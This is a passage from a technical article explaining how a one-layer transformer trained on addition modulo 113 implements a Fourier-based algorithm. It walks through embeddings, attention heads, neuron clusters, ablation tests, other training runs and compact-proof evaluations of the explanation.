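$$\cos(w_{14}\cdot 150) = (-0.768)(0.341) - (0.640)(0.940) = -0.864$$
$$\sin(w_{14}\cdot 150) = (0.640)(0.341) + (-0.768)(0.940) = -0.504$$

These are the cosine and sine of 37, and no step subtracted 113. The score for $c = 37$ is the sum of their squares, which is 1. The score for $c = 45$ is

$$(-0.864)(-0.890) + (-0.504)(-0.455) = 0.998$$

The right answer, 37, scores highest, but less than 0.002 above 45, because 45 is eight steps past 37 and eight steps at this frequency nearly complete a turn. The answer 29, eight steps the other way, scores the same as 45.

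### Constructive interference

Every frequency has this weakness when used alone. Since 113 is prime, multiplying the numbers 1 to 112 by any frequency and taking remainders modulo 113 gives the same numbers in a different order. So some wrong answer always lies 3.19° from the right one and scores 0.998, and changing the frequency only changes which answer that is. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, said that using several frequencies changes which answers come second, so that none is a close second overall. The table shows this for the mainline model's five frequencies, still with 37 as the right answer.

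| Frequency | Closest wrong answers | Score of 37 | Score of 45 | Score of 53 | Score of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29 and 45 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 | −0.997 |
| 35 | 79 and 108 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 | −0.207 |
| 41 | 26 and 48 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 | −0.608 |
| 42 | 2 and 72 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 | −0.969 |
| 52 | 87 and 100 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 | −0.990 |
| Sum | | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 | −3.77 |

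Frequency 35 deals with 45, which lies almost directly opposite 37 on its circle. It does nothing about 53, sixteen steps from 37, where frequencies 14 and 35 together reach 1.96 out of a possible 2. Frequency 52 brings that total down by 0.65. With all five added at equal weight, the right answer scores 5. The best wrong answers, 53 and its mirror image 21, score 2.59. Physicists call this constructive interference: the waves all peak together at one point and partly cancel everywhere else. (Nanda and colleagues make the same argument in an appendix, with two slips. They pair a distance of 16 with 89, when it should be 97, and give the frequency-52 wave there as −0.56.)

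The size of the gap matters because the softmax compares the exponentials of the logits. If the top logit leads every other by at least $\tau$, then the wrong answers together receive a probability of at most

$$\frac{P-1}{e^{\tau}+P-1}$$

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses a bound of this form in its analysis of the same task. If every wave has an amplitude of 10, frequency 14 alone gives a lead of about 0.015, and the right answer gets a probability of 7%. With all five frequencies, the lead is 24.1, and the wrong answers have a combined probability of less than four in a billion.

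A network could make up for a small lead by scaling up its logits, but a single wave would need an amplitude of about 10,300 to match the mainline model's loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Five waves of equal size would each need an amplitude of slightly less than 7. Training with weight decay therefore favors spreading the computation over several frequencies.

### How many frequencies

More frequencies would separate the answers further still. If a network used all 56 with equal weight, the right answer would score 56 and every wrong answer exactly −0.5. Zhao gives the tidier version of this fact, which includes the constant and counts each frequency in both directions:

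$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=0}^{P-1}\chi_k(a+b-c) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c = a+b \bmod P\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The full set of waves reproduces the addition table exactly. The correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer is 1.01 per wave with the full set, 0.48 with the five key frequencies, and almost zero with a single frequency.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) explains why a network can use far fewer than 56 frequencies. The largest possible lead for the correct answer requires every frequency. But if the neurons learn sine waves, a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough for a lead that grows with that logarithm, and the probability given to wrong answers then shrinks as the modulus grows. In the paper's experiments, the number of frequencies that networks used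 closely followed a logarithmic curve across a range of moduli.

The result gives the growth rate of the number of frequencies but not the constant, so it does not predict five frequencies for P = 113. Nanda and colleagues' other four runs with the same settings used three or four. The number also depends on the training method. On addition modulo 31, which has only 15 distinct frequencies, Sager and colleagues counted how many of the strongest input frequencies a network needed to keep 95% of its test accuracy. Networks trained with Adam needed 6.7 on average, and those trained with a different learning rule, DFC, needed 9.3.

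## Finding the algorithm in the weights

Nanda did not know the algorithm when he began, and nothing in the training steered the network towards it. Afterwards it seemed to him the obvious way for a neural network to add, but on AXRP he called it "emphatically not obvious in foresight". He started with a trained network, which he could run on every possible input, and other researchers' plots of how such networks arrange numbers. The slides of his talk *Mechanistic Interpretability & Mathematics* go from those plots to the Fourier transform, then to the shape of the logits, and finally to the algorithm.

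In *Grokking Modular Addition*, Balcells (2024) later repeated much of the analysis using exercises from ARENA, a training course in AI safety research. Balcells loaded saved copies of the mainline model rather than training a new one, so the results check the analysis but provide no evidence about other networks.

### Periodic heatmaps

One neuron's activations on all 12,769 pairs look like noise in a plain list, but they form a repeating pattern when arranged on a 113 by 113 grid of $a$ and $b$. Balcells found this rearrangement the most interesting idea in the exercise and the hardest to grasp.

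Averaged over all pairs, each attention head gives about half its weight to $a$ and half to $b$, which hides a periodic pattern. On the grid, the weight that head 0 gives to $a$ varies as a wave of frequency 35, and the activation of neuron 0 varies as a wave of frequency 42. Nanda and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in the other three heads and in the other neurons they plotted. Balcells also multiplied the weight matrices along the path from the embedding through each head to the neurons, leaving out the attention weights, and found that an input number's contribution to a neuron was again periodic.

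The network receives 5 and 6 as unrelated symbols, so a regular wave across the numbers in their usual order has to come from something it learned about addition. A table of memorised answers would not be expected to contain one. The heatmaps alone don't show how the network uses the waves, but they gave Nanda a reason to rewrite everything in the Fourier basis.

### The embedding

The embedding matrix $W_E$ has 128 rows and 113 columns, one column for each number. The waves appear only along the rows, which show how each of the 128 dimensions varies as the input runs from 0 to 112. Balcells at first expected to read the matrix column by column, looking for the 128 values that represent the number 5, for example.

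To find out which waves the embedding contains, write a wave $f$ as a list of 113 values and compute

$$\lVert W_E f\rVert$$

The product $W_E f$ is a vector of 128 numbers, and its norm measures how strongly the embedding represents the wave $f$. Multiplying $W_E$ by all 113 functions in the Fourier basis only rotates the matrix, so it can't add structure. In a random, untrained embedding, the norms are all about the same.

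In the mainline model, only frequencies 14, 31, 35, 41, 42 and 52 have a length well above zero. Weight decay shrinks weights that the network does not need, which strengthens the evidence that it uses these six. Each frequency has a cosine and a sine, so 12 waves account for nearly all of a matrix with 14,464 entries.

This matches the algorithm's first step, and it narrowed the search from 56 frequencies to six. Later parts of the network make no significant use of one of the six, frequency 31. Nanda and colleagues call the other five the key frequencies.

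### Attention

The next step is to multiply a wave in $a$ by a wave in $b$, which requires a nonlinear operation. A one-layer transformer has three candidates: the softmax in the attention heads, the multiplication of attention weights by the values the heads carry, and the ReLU in the neurons.

Two facts simplify the heads. The equals sign is the same in every input, so the query it sends to each head is fixed, and the score for the number $a$ can depend only on $a$. Each head's scores are therefore a lookup table $C$ with 113 entries, and the head uses the same table for $b$. The other fact is that the heads give almost no weight to the equals sign itself, and removing what little they do give changes nothing. That leaves a softmax over two scores, which is the S-shaped sigmoid function $\sigma$ of their difference:

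$$A_a = \frac{e^{C[a]}}{e^{C[a]}+e^{C[b]}} = \sigma\big(C[a]-C[b]\big), \qquad A_b = 1-A_a$$

Nanda and colleagues then fitted a single wave to each table. These waves explained 99.0%, 95.2%, 99.1% and 92.4% of the variance in the tables of heads 0 to 3.

The sigmoid also turned out to be nearly straight over the inputs it receives. This is surprising, because the difference between two scores runs from about −5 to 5, and a sigmoid flattens out well inside that range. Still, a straight line explains 97.5% of the variance, and putting the line in place of the sigmoid slightly lowers the test loss. The attention weight is then a constant plus a difference of waves:

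$$A_a \approx 0.5 + \alpha(\cos\theta_a - \cos\theta_b) + \beta(\sin\theta_a - \sin\theta_b)$$

Here $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two inputs at the head's frequency. The table lists the fitted values and the frequencies in the vectors that each head moves to the equals sign.

| Head | Frequency of attention | α | β | Variance explained | Frequencies carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
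| 0 | 35 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 99.03% | almost only 35 |
| 1 | 42 | 0.27 | −0.04 | 98.49% | all five, 42 the largest |
| 2 | 52 | 0.29 | −0.05 | 99.07% | almost only 52 |
| 3 | 42 | −0.26 | 0.04 | 97.91% | all five, 42 the largest |

The formula can't be exact. For head 0 it reaches about 1.09 at its peak, and an attention weight can't exceed 1.

#### Heads 0 and 2

Write $v(a)$ and $v(b)$ for the vectors that a head would carry from each input if it gave that input its full weight. The head's output is the weighted average of the two, which rearranges to

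$$A_a v(a) + A_b v(b) = \tfrac12\big(v(a)+v(b)\big) + \big(A_a-\tfrac12\big)\big(v(a)-v(b)\big)$$

The last term multiplies a difference of waves by another difference. In heads 0 and 2, both have the same frequency. Suppose, to keep the algebra short, that the attention follows a cosine and that one component of $v$ is a sine. The product is then

$$(\cos\theta_a-\cos\theta_b)(\sin\theta_a-\sin\theta_b) = \tfrac12\sin 2\theta_a + \tfrac12\sin 2\theta_b - \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)$$

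So the head produces the sine of the summed angle, one of the two quantities the algorithm needs, in a single step. The two by-products each depend on only one input and have double the frequency. Doubling 35 and 52 gives 70 and 104, which fold back to 43 and 9 in the range 1 to 56, and neither of those is a key frequency.

#### Heads 1 and 3

Heads 1 and 3 have nearly opposite attention patterns. Whatever weight head 1 gives to $a$, head 3 gives to $b$. Nanda and colleagues also found that the vectors the two heads carry are almost the same. Added together, their outputs are

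$$\big[A_a v(a) + A_b v(b)\big] + \big[A_b v(a) + A_a v(b)\big] = v(a) + v(b)$$

The wavy weighting cancels at all five key frequencies, leaving the plain sum of the two inputs' waves. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that the network uses two of its four heads to enlarge it.

Heads 0 and 2 carry almost nothing at frequencies 14, 41 and 42. If the cancellation were perfect, the waves at those frequencies would reach the equals sign without having been multiplied together, and the neurons would have to do all the multiplying for three of the five frequencies.

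### Neurons

Nanda had expected attention to do the multiplying and found the role of the ReLUs very surprising. A ReLU's cut-off at zero doesn't look like multiplication, but it makes the effect of one input depend on the other. When $\cos\theta_b$ is low, the neuron is off and small changes in $\cos\theta_a$ do nothing. When $\cos\theta_b$ is high, every change in $\cos\theta_a$ passes through. Nanda's example puts numbers on this:

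$$\text{ReLU}(0.5+\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b) \approx 0.71 + 0.695\cos\theta_a + 0.695\cos\theta_b + 0.43\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b$$

The rectangle test from the previous section shows that the two cosines interact. The neuron outputs 2.5 when both cosines are 1, 0.5 when one is 1 and the other is −1, and 0 when both are −1. If the neuron only added a function of one cosine to a function of the other, the two pairs of opposite corners would have equal sums, but the sums are 2.5 and 1. The approximation is rough where the neuron is off, giving −0.25 at the corner where the true output is 0. Balcells did not fully follow the argument in the ARENA materials and took this step on trust.

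#### Clusters of one frequency

Nanda and colleagues tried to describe each neuron with nine terms, all at one frequency: a constant, the cosine and sine of $\theta_a$ and of $\theta_b$, and the four products of a cosine or sine of $\theta_a$ with a cosine or sine of $\theta_b$. To choose that frequency, Balcells's code subtracts the neuron's average activation, takes the two-dimensional Fourier transform of its grid, adds up the squared coefficients for each frequency, and picks the frequency with the largest total.

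For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. A grid of unrelated numbers would have about 0.06% of its variance at any one frequency. Balcells found the same five frequencies and sorted the neurons as follows.

| Frequency | Neurons |
|---|---|
| 14 | 44 |
| 35 | 93 |
| 41 | 145 |
| 42 | 87 |
| 52 | 64 |
| No single frequency above 85% | 79 |

The cut-off of 85% makes little difference. Balcells puts the neurons in the five clusters at between 93% and 100%, well clear of it.

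On AXRP, Nanda pointed out that this makes each cluster "rank nine", however many neurons it has. The 145 neurons at frequency 41 are, to a good approximation, 145 different mixtures of the same nine patterns. Each product uses only one frequency, so the network has in effect split into five smaller ones that run side by side. Terms that mix frequencies, such as $\cos(w_{14}a)\cos(w_{35}b)$, would be useless for finding $a+b$, and they are close to zero in the transform of the neurons' activations.

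#### Neuron 0

Nanda gives the coefficients for neuron 0, which belongs to the cluster at frequency 42. Its activation is approximately

$$\begin{aligned}109 &- 39(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b) - 76(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\\ &- 10\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b + 38\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b\\ &+ 36(\cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b+\sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b)\end{aligned}$$

This explains more than 90% of the neuron's variance. (The coefficients apply to basis waves scaled to length 1, so 109 corresponds to an average activation of about 0.96.) The trigonometric identities for sums and differences turn the four products into

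$$-24\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) + 36\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) + 14\cos(\theta_a-\theta_b)$$

The part that depends on $a+b$ has an amplitude of about 43, compared with 14 for the part that depends on $a-b$. So this neuron already contains a fairly strong wave in $a+b$, mixed with waves in $a$ alone and $b$ alone that the algorithm doesn't need.

The peaks are close to where a ReLU would put them. The waves in $a$ alone and $b$ alone both peak at an angle of 243°. Passing the sum of two such waves through a ReLU should give a wave in $a+b$ that peaks at twice that angle, 486°, which is equivalent to 126°. The peak calculated from the coefficients is at 124°.

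The amplitudes fit less well. Any function of the sum of two equal waves, including a ReLU, contains equally strong waves in $a-b$ and $a+b$. In neuron 0 the wave in $a+b$ is three times as strong as the wave in $a-b$, so the ReLU can't be the only source of the neuron's products. The network's only other multiplication is in attention. In the account above, heads 1 and 3 cancel each other's contribution at frequency 42, but most likely they don't cancel completely. Nanda describes the network as using both attention and ReLUs to multiply, and considers the details highly convoluted.

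### From neurons to logits

The neuron-logit map $W_L$ has 57,856 entries. Nanda and colleagues took a Fourier transform along the logit side, as they had done along the input side of the embedding. Only ten waves in $c$ have a significant length, the cosine and sine of each key frequency. The matrix is therefore close to

$$W_L \approx \sum_{k} \cos(w_k)\,u_k^T + \sin(w_k)\,v_k^T, \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

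Here $\cos(w_k)$ is the list of 113 values $\cos(w_k c)$, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ are lists of 512 weights, one for each neuron. The difference between $W_L$ and this formula has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) less than 0.55% of that of $W_L$.

The logits therefore depend on the 512 neurons almost entirely through ten weighted sums. $W_L$ also maps each cluster of neurons to outputs at that cluster's frequency. Nanda and colleagues plotted the columns of $W_L$ for the 44 neurons at frequency 14 and found only the cosine and sine of frequency 14 in $c$.

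This makes the explanation testable. If the network uses the algorithm, the weighted sum $u_k\cdot\text{MLP}(a,b)$ must be a multiple of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$, because the network multiplies it by $\cos(w_k c)$, and $v_k\cdot\text{MLP}(a,b)$ must be a multiple of $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. Nanda and colleagues computed each weighted sum for all 12,769 pairs and took its two-dimensional Fourier transform. The table gives six of the ten results, and its first column gives the frequency used in each row's angles.

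| Wave in $c$ | Two largest terms in the weighted sum | Closest single wave | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| cosine, 14 | $44.6\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - 43.6\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$ | $44.1\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)$ | 93.2% |
| sine, 14 | $44.1\sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + 44.1\cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$ | $44.1\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)$ | 93.5% |
| cosine, 42 | $64.6\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - 68.5\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$ | $66.6\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)$ | 96.4% |
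| sine, 42 | $67.8\sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + 67.8\cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$ | $67.8\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)$ | 96.4% |
| cosine, 52 | $60.5\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - 65.5\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$ | $63.0\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)$ | 97.4% |
| sine, 52 | $64.5\sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + 64.5\cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$ | $64.5\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)$ | 98.2% |

These are the identities for the cosine and sine of a sum, with the right signs. The cosine rows are better evidence of this than the sine rows. Any network that treats $a$ and $b$ alike must give the two terms in each sine row equal weight, but that symmetry doesn't require the cosine product and the sine product in the cosine rows to have nearly equal and opposite coefficients, as they do here.

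The two rows for each frequency also need to have the same amplitude, because the last step of the algorithm adds $\cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c)$ to $\sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$ with equal weight. Unequal weights would add an unwanted wave in $a+b+c$. In the mainline model, the two amplitudes differ by less than 2.5% at every key frequency.

#### How the unwanted waves cancel

In neuron 0, the wave in $a-b$ is a third as strong as the wave in $a+b$. In the weighted sum of neurons for the cosine at frequency 42, it is only about 3% as strong. The waves in $a$ alone and $b$ alone also largely disappear in the sum. Nanda found that these terms cancel when the network combines the neurons.

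A simplified cluster shows how that can happen. Suppose the neurons are identical except that each one's waves in $a$ and $b$ peak at a different angle $\varphi$. Its output then contains

$$\cos(\theta_a-\varphi)+\cos(\theta_b-\varphi), \qquad \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-2\varphi), \qquad \cos(\theta_a-\theta_b)$$

The neurons' outputs can be added up with a weight of $\cos 2\varphi$ on each. If the angles $\varphi$ are evenly spread around the circle, the single-input waves and the wave in $a-b$ sum to zero. The wave in $a+b$ does not cancel, because its shift of $2\varphi$ matches the angle in the weights, so the total is a multiple of $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)$. Weights of $\sin 2\varphi$ give a multiple of $\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)$ instead. This would explain why the network uses dozens of neurons at a frequency even though nine patterns describe them all.

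#### The logits

The same structure should then be visible in the network's output. In the algorithm's formula, the logits are a sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ terms, one for each key frequency and each with its own coefficient. Nanda and colleagues chose the five coefficients that best fit the network's logits. There are 113 logits for each of 12,769 input pairs, about 1.44 million values, and the fitted formula explains 95% of their variance. The fit alone describes the network's output but not how the network computes it. Together with the weighted sums, it connects the neurons to the answer through the network's weights.

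### What stayed unexplained

Nanda does not know why the embedding includes frequency 31, which no cluster of neurons uses. On AXRP he said he would be very surprised if networks did not keep "vestigial organs", parts that were useful early in training and that a later algorithm replaced, though he knew of no concrete example. Frequency 31 is probably not one. Weight decay alone would have shrunk it to less than 1% of its size within 5,000 epochs, and the mainline model had finished grokking by about epoch 14,000 and trained until epoch 40,000. Something probably still maintains that wave, perhaps a use too small to show up in the analysis.

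The 79 neurons outside the five clusters are a larger gap. Their inputs are always positive, so the ReLU never cuts anything off and they only add and rescale. Balcells kept only the terms at the key frequency in the other 433 neurons and measured the loss with and without these 79. It was 1.87 × 10⁻⁷ with them and 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ without, six times higher though still tiny, so they contribute something. Since they can't multiply, they may pass on products that the attention heads have already made, or they may help to cancel leftover waves in $a$ alone and $b$ alone. Nanda was not sure what use they are, and Balcells did not settle the question.

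The account does not cover the change near epoch 43,000 of the original run, when the heads began attending to the equals sign. The training loss and the loss computed from the waves in $a+b$ alone fell a little further, while the test loss rose. Nanda suspected that more circuitry was forming but did not investigate. After this change the softmax no longer reduces to a sigmoid of two scores, so the analysis of the heads would have to be redone.

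## Testing the explanation

A formula can fit a network's activity closely and still miss part of what produces its answers. The five cosines leave 5% of the logits' variance unexplained, which could be harmless noise or could come from a second method that works alongside the waves. Measuring the fit can't separate these possibilities, so Nanda and colleagues used ablation, which means deleting parts of the network or replacing them with something simpler, then measuring the loss again to see how much performance suffers.

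The account would fail these tests if deleting everything outside the key frequencies seriously hurt performance, because the network would then be relying on something the account leaves out. It would also fail if the network still answered well without its key frequencies, because the network would then not need the algorithm. The intact mainline model has a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with about 4.73 for guessing.

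### Changing the mainline model

The table gives the loss after each change to the mainline model.

| Part | Change | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Intact network | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attention | Straight line in place of the sigmoid | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neurons | Nine-term formulas in place of 433 neurons | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neurons | Only the waves in $a+b$ kept | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Neurons | Only the ten directions in $W_L$ kept | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
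| Neurons | Those ten directions removed | 5.27 |
| Logits | Only the key frequencies kept | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Logits | Five fitted cosines in place of the logits | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Nanda and colleagues replaced the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. They left the other 79 neurons as they were, so this test does not cover them.

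The ten weighted sums that $W_L$ takes correspond to ten directions in the 512-dimensional space of neuron activity. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing only those directions, which left the other 502 dimensions in place, raised the loss to 5.27. That is worse than guessing. It corresponds to a probability of about 0.5% on the right answer, compared with 0.9% for a guess.

For the logits, Nanda and colleagues took the two-dimensional Fourier transform over all pairs and set chosen frequencies to zero. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. They then kept just 40 of the 12,769 components, and the loss fell by 70%. (Forty is eight per key frequency, presumably the four products plus the four waves in $a$ or $b$ alone.)

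The result of an ablation can depend heavily on what replaces the deleted part. When Nanda and colleagues set the connection that bypasses the attention heads to zero, the loss rose to 19.1. At the equals sign, this connection carries only the embeddings of the equals sign and its position, which are the same for every input. They hold no information about $a$ or $b$, but they shift every neuron's input by a fixed amount and so affect where the ReLUs cut off. Replacing this constant signal with its average would have changed nothing. The choice mattered much less for the bypass around the neurons, where using the average gave a loss of 7.25 × 10⁻⁷, slightly below the loss from deleting the connection.

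### Why the simplified network does better

Four of the changes in the table cut the loss by half or more, but the loss is so small that a slight change in the logits can do this. A loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ means that the right answer's logit leads the others by between 15 and 20, and the loss shrinks exponentially as that lead grows. Raising every lead by 1.6 would bring the loss down to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the terms outside the five cosines reduce the lead by about a tenth.

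Nanda and colleagues take the improvement as confirmation, and it is evidence against a second method of adding. If the discarded terms had helped the network add, removing them would have raised its test loss. But the test loss can't detect answers that the network has memorised for its training pairs. Detecting those requires a measurement on the training data, such as the "excluded loss" that Nanda and colleagues used when they studied how the network developed.

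A lower loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five-cosine formula is a correct way to add modulo 113 and would give good answers whatever the network was doing. Replacing the logits with the addition table would also bring the loss near zero, without showing anything about the network. The test with five fitted cosines is open to this objection, although Nanda and colleagues fitted the sizes of the cosines to the network's logits. The tests on the ten directions are more convincing, since they use the network's own neurons and weights and delete only what should be irrelevant if the explanation is right.

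An exact description of the network would reproduce its flaws, including its loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, but the five cosines give a loss five times smaller. The discarded terms hardly matter for explaining how the network gets its answers right. They matter a great deal for explaining which pairs it is least confident on, and the explanation doesn't cover them. They are most likely leftovers that the neurons fail to cancel perfectly. Training would do little to remove them, because removing them would lower the loss by only about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

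These tests also change only one part of the network at a time. Small errors in several parts could add up if all the replacements were made at once.

### Other seeds, depths and primes

Nanda and colleagues repeated the logit test on four more networks with the same settings and different random starting points.

| Seed | Key frequencies | Loss | Key frequencies removed | Only key frequencies kept |
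|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The frequencies differ from run to run, but the results are close to those of the mainline model. In all four networks, a single wave in $a+b$ explains between 92.7% and 99.3% of the variance of each weighted sum of neurons that $W_L$ uses.

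Seed 2 is less tidy than the others. Its cosine and sine amplitudes at frequency 40 are 98.2 and 81.3, a much larger mismatch than any in the mainline model. This mismatch produces an unwanted wave in $a+b+c$ about 9% as strong as the wave in $a+b-c$.

They also analysed 27 networks with other training-data fractions, depths, primes and kinds of regularisation. For these they report how well the waves fit, rather than the loss after removing frequencies.

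| Networks | Number | Logit variance explained | Neuron sums' variance explained | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 113, 40–90% of the pairs | 6 | 63.9–99.0% | 83.3–98.9% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| P = 109 | 5 | 95.2–98.5% | 94.7–98.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| P = 53 | 5 | 88.5–98.2% | 90.2–98.3% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two layers | 5 | 84.0–91.8% | 71.9–95.2% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.065 |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 3 | 86.1–89.4% | 85.6–88.9% | below 10⁻⁸ to 0.020 |
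| Dropout, p = 0.2 | 3 | 71.3–74.2% | 65.0–71.4% | 0.20 to 0.45 |

The 63.9% comes from the network that trained on 80% of the pairs. Nanda and colleagues identified only two key frequencies in it, 38 and 41, and two waves separate the answers poorly. If both have an amplitude of 1, the right answer leads the best wrong one by only 0.15, compared with 2.41 for the mainline model's five frequencies. The network's loss is still only 5.83 × 10⁻⁷, so it probably uses something besides these two waves, perhaps weaker frequencies that the search missed. Its neurons contain the expected waves in $a+b$, with 94.1% of the variance explained, so the unexplained part of the logits must come from elsewhere.

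Another weakness is that a single wave fits some neuron sums poorly. In the networks trained on 40% and 50% of the pairs, it explains 83.3% and 85.2% of the variance in the sums on average, but the standard deviations are 26 and 28 percentage points. Since a wave can't explain more than 100%, a spread that wide means that in each network it explains less than 60% of the variance in at least one sum.

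The networks trained with dropout fit the pattern least well. They use five to nine frequencies, and their embeddings are not sparse in the Fourier basis. The Gini coefficient is 0 when the strength is spread evenly over all frequencies and approaches 1 when it is concentrated in a few. It is 0.19 to 0.26 for the dropout networks' embeddings, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for those of the other networks. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the dropout networks needed longer training, and that a network that loses neurons at random has to keep spare copies of its computation.

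The ICLR paper concludes that every network trained with weight decay that generalised uses "some variation" of the Fourier multiplication algorithm. There is strong evidence that all these networks use waves. The evidence that they combine the waves as the mainline model does is weaker, because a good fit to cosines of $a+b-c$ does not rule out related algorithms such as the Pizza algorithm.

### What "fully" covers

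In the abstract of the 2023 paper, Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm" these networks learn. For the mainline model, this claim holds up well for the algorithm but is too strong for the whole network, given the 79 neurons with no clear function and the unused frequency 31.

A more serious gap concerns the 433 neurons that do fit the account. Nanda and colleagues fitted the nine-term formula to the neurons' recorded activations, so it describes what the neurons output, but nobody had derived it from the weights that feed them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that the earlier work treated the neurons as a black box. It also argues that checking a description of the neurons on every possible input gives no insight into how they work, because the list of results is as long as the behaviour it is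 meant to explain.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

That criticism depends on being able to measure how much an explanation compresses. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) provide a way to do this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least $b$, then measure how high $b$ is and how long the proof is. Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the 2023 paper, worked on both this paper and the one by Yip and colleagues.

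The proof has two parts. The first is a short mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of the same type. The second is a record of that calculation on the weights of the network in question. The record makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure length by counting arithmetic operations.

Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation, while a proof with no calculation can guarantee only that accuracy is at least zero. An explanation makes it possible to skip some operations. For example, if a large table of attention scores depends only on the size of one number, a short list can replace the table. The proof still has to account for the difference between the two. An ordinary ablation would set that difference to zero or to its average, but a proof has to assume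 the most damaging value it could take, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". If the explanation is wrong, the differences are large and the proof can guarantee little about accuracy.

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on a simpler task than modular addition, finding the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no neurons, which were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, then copies whatever it attends to. The table shows some of the 102 proof strategies they tried.

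| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of the network | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining error terms | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five points lower. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that is right on the relevant inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) must also be right on inputs that mix them. The proof therefore doesn't require running the network on all 16.8 million inputs.

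Shorter proofs needed more knowledge of the network and gave weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of the same length, more accurate explanations gave tighter guarantees. The clearest example is a proof that treats the attention scores as depending on a single direction. It guaranteed higher accuracy for networks that came closer to meeting this assumption, although this closeness explained only about 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy between networks.

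A weak guarantee does not always mean that the explanation is wrong. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the errors were small and did not build up in the actual network. But the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so its limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee was useless. They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why random errors fail to add up across a network, and suggest that guarantees for the typical case might eventually replace guarantees for the worst case.

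For the mainline model, such a proof would serve to grade the explanation, since anyone can measure the model's accuracy by running all 12,769 pairs. It could do the same for explanations of other networks, however researchers found them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose because they reward accuracy and simplicity together, and it cites further work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

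### The neurons as numerical integration

Yip and colleagues applied this standard to modular addition. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 59, and fixed every attention weight at one half, so that attention simply averages the two inputs and the neurons do all the multiplying. They trained it on 80% of the pairs for 10,000 epochs, with a weight decay of 0.01.

Averaging two waves of the same frequency gives

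$$\tfrac12(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b) = \cos\!\Big(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\Big)$$

The neurons therefore receive half the angle they need and have to double it. Yip and colleagues found how they do it by comparing the shifts of each neuron's input and output waves. When the input wave is shifted by an angle $\phi$, the wave in the neuron's output weights is shifted by almost exactly $2\phi$, as in the simplified cluster in the previous section.

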